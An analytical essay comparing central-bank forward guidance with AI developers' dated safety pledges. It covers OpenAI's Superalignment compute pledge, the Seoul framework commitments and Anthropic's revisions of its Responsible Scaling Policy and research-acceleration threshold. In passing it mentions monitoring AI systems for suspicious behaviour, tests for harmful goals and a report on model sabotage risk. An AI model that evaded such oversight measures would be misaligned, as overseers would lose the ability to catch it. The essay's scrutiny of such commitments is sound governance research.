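Businesses understood the guidance better than households did. Between 75% and 90% of firms in two surveys could pick the actual guidance from a list, compared with about 20% of households. Nearly half of firms, but fewer than a quarter of households, said it had led them to expect low rates for longer. Most of the firms also said it had made them more confident about the economy. About as many households felt less confident as felt more confident, perhaps because savers disliked low rates.

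According to the Bank of England's minutes for November 2013, most economists surveyed by Reuters expected a rate rise within two quarters of unemployment reaching 7%. By late January, economists had brought forward the date they expected unemployment to reach the threshold by about 18 months, but the date they expected the first rate rise by only six months. The average gap between the two dates had grown from about one quarter to five.

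### Telling an honest revision from an evasion

Carney defended the Bank by pointing to what it had learned about the labour market. Growth had beaten the Bank's forecast, but wages had risen much less than it expected at that level of unemployment, which suggested more slack. If the Bank had followed past relationships between growth and interest rates, it would already have raised its rate several times. Carney (2014) wrote in *Report to the Treasury Select Committee* that this would clearly have been a mistake. He called the new guidance "an expectation, not a promise". Kuroda could make a similar case, since no responsible forecaster would have kept to a 2015 date after oil prices collapsed.

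McFadden, unpersuaded, compared the Bank to "an unreliable boyfriend, one day hot, one day cold". Another member, Jesse Norman, feared a return to "smoke and mirrors", because the Bank's view could change whenever the data did.

Kydland and Prescott's argument strengthens that complaint. A policymaker who breaks a promise after people have relied on it is also doing what looks best at the time. Carney told the committee that many firms had hired and invested because of the guidance, so the Bank had already benefited from it by the time it made the revision. A bank that merely found its old rule inconvenient could just as easily have said that the facts had changed.

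In principle, a revision is honest if the maker of the pledge would have accepted it at the start, knowing what it learned later. But outsiders cannot observe whether the Bank would have wanted the revised rule in August 2013 had it known how weak productivity and wages would be. They can check the unemployment rate but not spare capacity, which Deputy Governor Charles Bean described to the Treasury Committee as a comparison with "some unobserved counterfactual". The revision replaced a figure that anyone could look up with one that the Bank estimated itself, and the Bank's staff had just lowered their estimate of sustainable unemployment. The same difficulty arises when an AI developer rewrites a capability threshold as its models approach it.

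Still, outsiders had some evidence in the British case, and most of it favours the Bank of England. The Bank had said in advance that 7% unemployment would lead only to a reassessment. Before it announced its new guidance, the economists in the January poll, who had no promise to defend, had already drawn a similar distinction between the threshold and the first rate rise. A bank that has promised low rates is also usually tempted to raise them early. The fall in unemployment freed the Bank to do so, but it left the rate unchanged for years.

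Japan's record seems to reflect poorly on the bank's forecasting but doesn't suggest that it was shirking. An unbiased forecaster should bring a date forward about as often as push it back. If each of the six revisions to the inflation date had an even chance of going either way, the chance of six delays in a row would be 1 in 64. That calculation overstates the case against the bank, since one fall in oil prices could cause several delays. But the growth forecasts did not worsen in the same way, which suggests that the inflation dates were partly meant to encourage people. The bank tried one new measure after another and still could not reach its inflation target, and no penalty for missing the deadline would have changed that. It could have announced later dates, but that might have weakened the expectation of higher inflation that it was trying to create.

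That kind of bias takes time to detect. By January 2016 the Bank of Japan had pushed its date back three times, but even an unbiased forecaster would have a one in eight chance of doing that.

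## AI developers' pledges with due dates, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made a promise about how it would divide its chips among research teams, due in July 2027. Unlike Japan's inflation rate, an AI company's division of its chips is something only the company can measure.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a research team that would look for ways to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The company thought superintelligence could arrive before 2030. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contained two promises, each with a four-year deadline. OpenAI said it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (computing power) to the problem. It also aimed to solve the core technical challenges, though it admitted that it might fail. OpenAI controlled how it used its compute, much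 as the Reserve Bank of Australia controlled its bond purchases.

OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit, asking researchers to join in the sentence after it pledged 20% of its compute. Anyone who took a job because of that figure acted on the promise before OpenAI had delivered much of it, which is how a plan becomes time inconsistent.

OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later, in May 2024, and reassigned its roughly 25 members. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left the company the same week. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for more between reviews.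 The six spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Five of Kahn's six sources pointed to a change in who held power. In November 2023 Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within days. The five said that the team's access to compute got worse after that, and that nobody else on the team had the influence to argue for its share. The sixth said the trouble had begun at the outset. A lack of chips does not explain the shortfall, because OpenAI had them and used them for other things. The deadline does not explain it either, because it was still more than three years away.

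### How much 20% was

One source told Kahn that OpenAI never explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The source's three possible readings then give very different amounts:

| Reading of the pledge | Total over four years | Amount due by mid-May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of the four years | 80 units | about 17 units |
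| 5% in each of the four years | 20 units | about 4 units |
| 1% in each of the first three years, the rest in the fourth | 20 units | about 1 unit |

On the last reading, OpenAI could give the team almost nothing in its first year and still be on schedule. Waiting would also make the promise easier to keep, because the 20% refers to a fixed amount of compute and the company's total has been growing. If the total doubled every year, OpenAI's chips could do 800 units of work in the year from July 2026, and the 17 units still owed would take up about 2% of them. The promise would therefore get easier to keep as the deadline approached, whereas in the inflation example the temptation to cheat is as strong in the last year as in the first. But safety research done in the fourth year would come too late for models trained in the first three.

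In mid-2024 members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to ask OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge, and requested an answer by 13 August. OpenAI replied that it still upheld the commitment and that the commitment had always covered safety work throughout the company. Altman likewise described the 20% as going to "safety efforts across the entire company" in a 1 August post quoted by NDTV.

The 2023 announcement partly supports this account, since OpenAI said then that it expected many teams to contribute. But it had promised the compute for superintelligence alignment and described the new team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safe. If those efforts also count, OpenAI could meet the pledge with work it would have done anyway. Its reply to the senators also replaced the announcement's four years with a "multi-year period", which removed the due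 date almost three years before it arrived. The Bank of Japan also replaced most of its dates long before they fell due.

In August 2026, after pausing some of its training, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its use of compute, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This compute is used to watch models while they run, and it is separate from the share that OpenAI set aside in 2023. However, the company could count it under the broader wording of 2024. If it did, the monitoring alone might satisfy the pledge, because OpenAI now has far more compute than in 2023.

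When the four years end, outsiders will be able to judge whether OpenAI kept its compute pledge only if they know how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and how much of that went to this research. The announcement did not give the first figure, and OpenAI did not promise to publish the second. The research goal will be easier to judge, since OpenAI said a solution would have to convince other machine learning and safety researchers. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and have it do much of the work. Its current target for an automated AI researcher of any kind is March 2028, eight months after the four years end.

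### Sixteen companies and the Paris summit

The pledge that sixteen companies made in Seoul on 21 May 2024 was much easier to check. They promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit in France", according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text. The summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

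Each company also promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. If it could not bring the risk back below the threshold, it promised not to develop or release the model.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, recorded the position in December 2025. Combined with the publication dates, it gives the following picture for the original sixteen:

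| What the company had done | Companies |
|---|---|
| Already had a framework when it signed | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Published one within a few months | Naver |
| Published one in the last weeks before the summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft |
| Published a draft as the summit opened, and a final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Had published none by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

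IBM summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks from its models, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on devices such as phones. Mistral, the only French company among the sixteen, had no framework ready for the summit in Paris. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none in the summer of 2026.

The due date clearly affected when companies acted. Seven published a first framework or a draft in the almost nine months between the two summits, six of them in the last month. If they had chosen their dates at random, fewer than one would have published in that month on average. Companies that already had a framework also acted. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written at the Paris summit, Wildeford notes that Google DeepMind revised its framework and OpenAI released a progress report. Wildeford took this activity as a sign that the industry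 was serious about such commitments.

It is harder to tell whether the date led companies to write frameworks they would not otherwise have written. A company willing to sign in Seoul may have been planning one anyway. Still, five large companies without a framework all finished one within weeks of each other, just before a summit where governments and journalists would notice who lacked one. Publishing a framework also takes only a few people some months, and it need not delay a product. A company without a framework risked embarrassment at the summit, but nobody had a reason to read the frameworks closely because of it.

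Nine days after the summit opened, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the signatories had not fully kept the promise. Its press release, republished by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), named Mistral, Meta and xAI, two of which had published a document by the deadline.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added more companies on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit. METR lists two companies from outside the original sixteen, 01.AI and MiniMax, that had agreed to the commitments but had no framework by December 2025. The deadline can hardly influence a company that signs only days before it, or after it has passed.

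### xAI's second deadline

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, gave itself a further deadline. It marked the document that it published on 10 February 2025 as a draft, and wrote that it planned to release a revised version within three months. The draft applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing, so it placed no limits on anything the company was then building or selling.

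xAI had published nothing by 10 May, when the three months ended. In July it released Grok 4, its most capable model up to then. It published the revised framework on 20 August, more than three months late.

xAI probably could have met its May deadline. It already had a draft, nine other signatories had completed a framework by February, and it could have finished the document without delaying Grok 4. In February, xAI's absence would have stood out because half a dozen rivals were publishing in the same weeks. The main difference in May was that there was no summit and no other company had a document due, so xAI would have gained little by being punctual.

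xAI faced few visible consequences for missing the date. By December 2025, METR listed it among the companies with a published framework, without distinguishing punctual companies from late ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade and moved it from fourth place to seventh, but the index covers many other aspects of safety, and the fall came a year after the missed deadline. In the same edition, Meta, which the Midas Project had also criticised in February 2025, rose from sixth place to fourth.

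### A promise that lasts until regulation arrives

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have insiders and outsiders try to make their models misbehave before release, to report publicly on what the models can do, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The commitments had no dates, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the companies intended to keep them until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

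In theory, ending the promise when a law replaces it is better than ending it on a set date. Nobody knew when that law would come, so the promise need not lose its force ahead of a known last day. But reputation protects a promise only if others can notice a breach, and the White House created no means of checking compliance. The end condition is also vague. A state law might cover some of the same issues, as California's requirement for frameworks does, and nothing in the commitments settles whether that would be enough to end them.

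It was also debatable which models the pledges covered. The first seven companies limited their promises to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which in July 2023 meant models stronger than GPT-4. For the eight that joined in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. A new flagship model from a company well behind the leaders could therefore be covered under the September wording but not the July wording.

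To test how far the companies had got, Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. For each of the 16 companies, they searched for evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point only if they found enough. They ignored leaks and press reports, so each company's score depended on what it had chosen to disclose.

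The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, took the top six places, with scores of at least 60%. Protection of model weights had the lowest average, 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged a little over 50%.

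These figures measure disclosure more than conduct. A company may guard its weights well and prefer not to describe how, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Several of the eleven zeros went to companies that mostly do not develop their own models, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The study also has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show which actions companies took because of the promise and which they were already taking. Its low scores are good evidence that outsiders could not tell whether companies had kept their promises, but weak evidence that companies had broken them. The study recommends that signatories publish a report six months after they commit, setting out what they have done about each point, which would in effect be a due date.

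OpenAI's later statements suggest why such a date would help. After a Senate hearing in May 2025, a senator asked in writing whether the company still maintained its White House commitments. Altman replied that OpenAI "continues to prioritize" safe, secure and transparent development, without saying whether it maintained the commitments (U.S. Senate, 2025). Asked next about the Seoul commitments, he said that OpenAI "remains committed to fulfilling" them and referred to the progress report it had published just before the Paris summit. The deadline had given the company a progress report to cite. Politics may also have played a part, since President Biden had sought the White House commitments and a new administration had since revoked his executive order on AI.

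A company can also openly abandon an undated promise. Wildeford gives the example of Google, which promised in 2018, after employee protests, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Google withdrew that promise in early 2025, citing competition and a complicated world, at about the time it was revising its safety framework for Paris.

### A framework on time, and a promise that outsiders can check

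A company could meet the Paris deadline by publishing a document that committed it to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks that then existed. They used 65 weighted criteria, which they drew from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

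A young industry was bound to do badly by the standards of nuclear power, so Stelling and colleagues added a fairer comparison. They combined the best score that any of the twelve frameworks had achieved on each criterion into a single hypothetical framework. At least one AI company has already put each of its requirements in writing.

| Part of the framework | Median company | Best of all twelve combined |
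|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. Immature science does not easily explain this. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal audit, which requires no research breakthrough.

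Many of the commitments are worded so vaguely that they would be difficult to break. Companies write that they "may consider" a pause in development, or will act "as appropriate", often without naming who decides. They promise to develop protections without specifying them. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, because they rely on unmeasurable terms such as "severe". Several judge risk by comparison with their competitors, so if every company lowered its standards together, none would violate its commitment. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders often cannot determine whether a company has kept a commitment.

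That conclusion matters for the Seoul promise because the companies had agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached," according to the text in AGORA. They had also agreed to explain publicly any change in their approach. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had since weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that missing change logs made it hard to tell a sensible revision from a retreat. So a company could meet the promise's only deadline and still fall short on its undated commitments.

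The assessment scores what companies wrote, and a company may do better or worse in practice. It also focuses more on whether a commitment is present than on how good it is, and the scoring involves judgement. Anthropic published first and scored highest, while Cohere published in the last weeks before the deadline and scored lowest, but two companies are too few to show that haste made the frameworks worse.

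xAI's August framework is a useful test of the difference between punctual and checkable, since it was late but contained numbers. The company said it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the requests that xAI wanted it to refuse. It set a second limit using MASK, a public test of whether a model will lie under pressure, and other researchers can run that test themselves. xAI's limit was a dishonesty rate below one half, so a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass.

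## Anthropic's capability thresholds, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its central promise, which had no date, was that once a model reached a stated level of danger, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards before training or releasing it. Anthropic wrote the thresholds and tested its models against them, and by July 2026 it had revised the policy at least eight times. In November 2026 it told investors that it had met the policy's threshold for AI research. By then, meeting that threshold required much less of the company than it would have a year earlier.

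### The first version and its early lapses

Anthropic later described version 1 as a public promise that it would not "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 1 grouped those safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 to the next, more dangerous kind. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, that the company committed to pause development and release if it could not implement the required measures before reaching the next level.

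Version 1 did not define ASL-4, but Anthropic promised to do so by the time it reached ASL-3. The order matters because a company that writes the rule for a level well before reaching it doesn't yet know which of its products the rule will delay. Anthropic reached ASL-3 in May 2025. The policy then in force, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), contained little about ASL-4 beyond a sentence on protecting model weights from "state-level adversaries", with more to follow in a future update. By then Anthropic had also changed its promise to describing each threshold's safeguards "at minimum before training or deploying any model that reaches that threshold", which postponed the definition of ASL-4 by one level. Anthropic thus moved the deadline before it arrived, as the Bank of Japan did with its inflation dates. As Williams and Freund point out, the company never clearly defined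 the ASL-4 standards, and it removed them from the policy in 2026.

On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses from the policy's first year, including a round of evaluations finished three days late. The policy had required new evaluations every three months, and version 2.0, from October 2024, lengthened the interval to six. Anthropic explained that the extra days had let staff draw out more of the models' abilities, and that rushed tests would be worse. A hurried test can indeed miss a dangerous ability, but a three-day overrun justifies adding a week or two rather than three months. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would also consider a full assessment due whenever a model had four times the effective compute of the last one it had fully tested. (Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more hardware.) The longer interval was therefore only a backstop,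 and it becomes a weaker one as progress speeds up, because at double the pace six months brings as much change as a year used to.

Another lapse concerned the safety margin, the kind of buffer that the Carnegie Endowment primer recommends. Version 1 called for tests that would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from danger. Anthropic had not designed its tests in one domain to do this, and said its techniques could not yet make such predictions with confidence. Staff had also replaced one set of placeholder tests without amending the policy, and had left basic prompting techniques out of some other tests. Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk at most, and concluded that it needed better tracking and "more flexibility". It deserves credit for reporting the lapses, which outsiders would not otherwise know about, but it then changed the rules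 on the interval and the margin to fit its practice.

### A narrower security standard, eight days before it applied

Version 2.2, which Anthropic called a minor revision, took effect on 14 May 2025. It amended a footnote about insiders, meaning people with legitimate access who might steal a model. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard therefore no longer covered an engineer with the skill to smuggle out a model's weights and sell them to a criminal gang, or an unskilled employee blackmailed by a foreign intelligence service. Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time.

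Anthropic may have found, as the release approached, that it could not meet the standard as written, which would make this a clear case of weakening a promise just before it falls due. Alternatively, the standard may have been carelessly drafted, and staff may have noticed only when they had to certify compliance that the footnote covered attackers they had never planned to stop. Outsiders could tell which explanation is right if Anthropic had published a dated security plan that named the attackers it was preparing for. Its October 2024 outline includes simulated insider attacks and a programme against insider threats, but no statement of how capable an insider the company expected to stop.

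The same outline shows that the promise had led to real work. Seven months before ASL-3 applied, Anthropic described four layers of protection against people using a model to make weapons: checks on who gets special access, classifiers that screen requests and answers as they appear, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new ways around the safeguards. It planned to protect the model's weights by granting only temporary access, subject to more than one person's approval, and by planting fake weights as bait for thieves.

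Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons, but could no longer rule it out. Under Version 2.2, Anthropic would treat a model as past a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. A company that wanted to avoid ASL-3 could have cited the uncertainty to delay for another few months.

These safeguards had flaws. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's risk report of that month, reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. Nobody can know what safeguards Anthropic would have built without the policy, since any AI company has some reason to stop customers from making weapons and thieves from copying its product. But the threshold set the deadline for the work, and Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting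 of the policy, has stressed how much effort it took.

### What version 3.0 required at the AI research threshold

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, divides the old promises into two lists. The first covers what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. The second covers what it thinks every leading developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risks reliably low. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" the second list but does not commit to following it unilaterally. The new version also adds regular risk reports and a public roadmap of dated but non-binding safety goals.

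The difference is clearest for AI systems that do AI research. Such systems worry safety researchers because a company could lose control of its development if its models did most of the work, and because faster progress leaves less time to test each new model. In the table below, an "affirmative case" is a written argument that identifies the main dangers from models pursuing goals their makers did not intend and explains how the company has reduced those dangers to acceptable levels.

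| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | A model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | None |
| Duties at the lower threshold | ASL-3 security and an affirmative case | None |
| Higher threshold | A model can dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
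| Duties at the higher threshold | At least ASL-4 security, able to stop thieves with a state's resources, and probably an affirmative case | Pursue the relevant goals in the roadmap |
| Recommended to the whole industry | No such list | Security against state-level thieves, and a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become much more likely |

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. It repeated a warning from Opus 4.5 that ruling the threshold out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. Two weeks later it removed the threshold. The timing is suggestive because, under version 2.2's burden of proof, a little more doubt would have obliged Anthropic to treat the next model as having crossed it.

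Yet crossing the lower threshold would have required little extra work from Anthropic. ASL-3 security was already in place, and on the same day Anthropic also published a long report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, which included some of the content of an affirmative case. The higher threshold was much more demanding, because version 2.2 required security that could stop a foreign government. Williams and Freund note that the new single threshold uses the wording with which Anthropic had previously explained the higher one. So the higher threshold survived in February 2026, but Anthropic was no longer bound to have that level of security when a model reached it.

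### The argument over version 3.0

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that the level of catastrophic risk depends on all the leading developers. If Anthropic alone paused to build safeguards, less careful companies would take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit".

The second reason given was that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring a threshold crossed, because doing so would have brought very burdensome duties, perhaps a pause. The public might then get a false picture of the risk. A developer that tests its own models can keep its promise on paper by finding that they have not reached the threshold, and heavier duties make that finding more tempting.

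Karnofsky defended the change at length in a blog post, which Williams and Freund summarise. He called the move away from implied promises to pause the biggest change in version 3.0. He argued that nobody can currently achieve Level 5, the strictest level on a security scale developed by the research organisation RAND, and that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". Anthropic moved Level 4, which is meant to stop state-level thieves, to its list for the whole industry.

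Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and ended with a more favourable one. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have paused as promised and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used an escape clause, present in some form since version 1, that let it relax its safeguards if rivals were pressing ahead without them. Anthropic would then have been tempted to argue that its own models added little to the danger. Or it could openly drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third option because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than keep a commitment it won't follow.

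Their suggestions point to a fourth option, in which Anthropic would have replaced the pause with binding but less burdensome duties. They mention minimum staffing or spending for the roadmap's goals and a requirement that the board approve the release of models above a certain capability. A company can keep such promises even if its rivals make none, so competition doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't make them.

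The critics' complaint is mainly about trust. Many people had taken the pause commitment as binding, and Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave that impression and failed to correct it. Some critics also argue that the commitment was stronger than the company now suggests. Other developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may use its retreat as an excuse for their own. If the problem really is that no company can act alone, Anthropic's reasoning implies a need for stronger regulation, but Williams and Freund find that its lobbying for this lags behind.

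They were less troubled than others by the loss of the promised pause, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to carry it out. But lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on frameworks of this kind when they wrote their rules. If those lawmakers took the promise at face value, it could have persuaded them to leave more to the companies.

The end of the pause commitment also reduced the public criticism Anthropic could expect for taking a risk. Had it released a model without the safeguards it had promised, journalists and perhaps regulators would have been quick to attack it. Williams and Freund doubt that the reaction would be nearly as strong if the company published a risk report that called the danger unacceptable and then explained why it was going ahead.

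### How Anthropic redefined the trigger

Anthropic revised the policy again on 2 April 2026 after readers found the new threshold ambiguous. Doubling progress could mean that researchers became twice as productive, or that AI capabilities as a whole improved twice as fast. Anthropic chose the second meaning and said this did not significantly change the policy's substance.

The two readings are far apart, as a rough calculation by Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes plain. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing for herself. Capabilities improve both because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments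 matter equally,

$$\text{speed of finding better methods} \propto \sqrt{\text{research labour}},$$

so labour has to speed up by roughly the square of that figure. Cotra allows for some uncertainty about the size of the effect and arrives at 4 to 9 times, then raises this to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Under the same assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity would make better methods arrive about 1.4 times as fast and speed up overall progress by only about a fifth to a quarter. A developer would therefore reach the rejected threshold long before the chosen one. The clarification resolved the ambiguity in favour of the later trigger, though it was probably sincere, since version 3.0 did refer to AI progress and not to researchers' output.

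Two more updates followed in the spring. Version 3.2 gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic could meet the AI research threshold in the version that took effect in July. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress that Anthropic will "observe or expect". Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

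The July version measures the doubling against the progress Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also against the fastest sustained progress it had seen before such help. The second baseline can make the test harder to meet. If the fastest sustained pace was, say, 1.25 times the average for 2018 to 2024, progress would have to reach 2.5 times that average. The test also counts expected progress, which makes it easier to meet because the company need not wait for proof. This restores something like the buffer Anthropic had been unable to provide in 2024, although whether the threshold is met now depends on the company's own forecasts.

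### An acceleration of 1.97 against a threshold of 2

METR (2026), an outside reviewer, had already found fault with Anthropic's evidence in May 2026, when it reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but thought the report did not adequately show this. Anthropic had relied heavily on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

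In its next risk report, published on 14 August, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research low, but with less confidence, because its models now scored near the top of its best task-based tests. Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 in the public version but was less certain in the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

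METR read the private version and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, as both Brinsa and Zinner recount. At that rate, a year of work achieves what would once have taken about 23.6 months. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

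The measurement is also far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Most of its team concluded that by October, capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that the main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, with a margin of 1.5 to 2.8, and that other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October.

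Specialists interpret the evidence differently. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. Cotra, who had seen only the public material, concluded in early November that it had now done so. Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but it is also convenient for Anthropic.

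While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its account of the threshold changed with each version of the prospectus. In the first, on 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the third, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November and quoted by Zinner, it declared the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, in the technical document for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because the technical document concerns a single model and the prospectus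 concerns the company's direction.

The declaration fits Anthropic's argument about incentives. After making the consequences of crossing a threshold much less severe, the company admitted a crossing early, based on a forecast, when it could have kept disputing the exact figures. But it had other reasons to be candid. METR had published its findings five days before, and a company that sells shares can be sued for misleading investors about a known risk. It's impossible to say how much each of these mattered.

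Outsiders also cannot check the forecast. METR says the redactions kept it from describing some material, including predictions for future models. Anthropic did not disclose in the filing which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when it expected it.

### What followed from meeting the threshold

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing anything. The policy instead contains plans for this stage. Anthropic intends to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, which it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models have harmful goals. It aims for its own testers to find more ways around its safeguards than all participants in its public bounty programmes combined.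 Anthropic will describe its progress in risk reports that outsiders may review.

Anthropic had spent three years drafting the threshold, and the public learned of the crossing from a paragraph in its prospectus. The company wrote in the filing that it was still examining the data and "evaluating the implications". Two days later, Zinner found no announcement of the crossing in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

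Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have needed security against theft by state-level attackers before it trained or deployed a model that reached the higher threshold. The November declaration might not have triggered this requirement, because it concerned expected progress, not an existing model. But Anthropic would still have had to meet the standard before training the models it expected, give up those models, use its escape clause, or rewrite the policy under far more scrutiny than it faced in February.

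### Why the promise gave way

The endgame in the reputation models requires a known last period. Anthropic could see none ahead, and it was about to ask thousands of new shareholders to trust it. Its record does, however, show a tendency to loosen duties shortly before they applied. It changed the insider footnote eight days before ASL-3 took effect, and it removed the lower research threshold while finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached that threshold.

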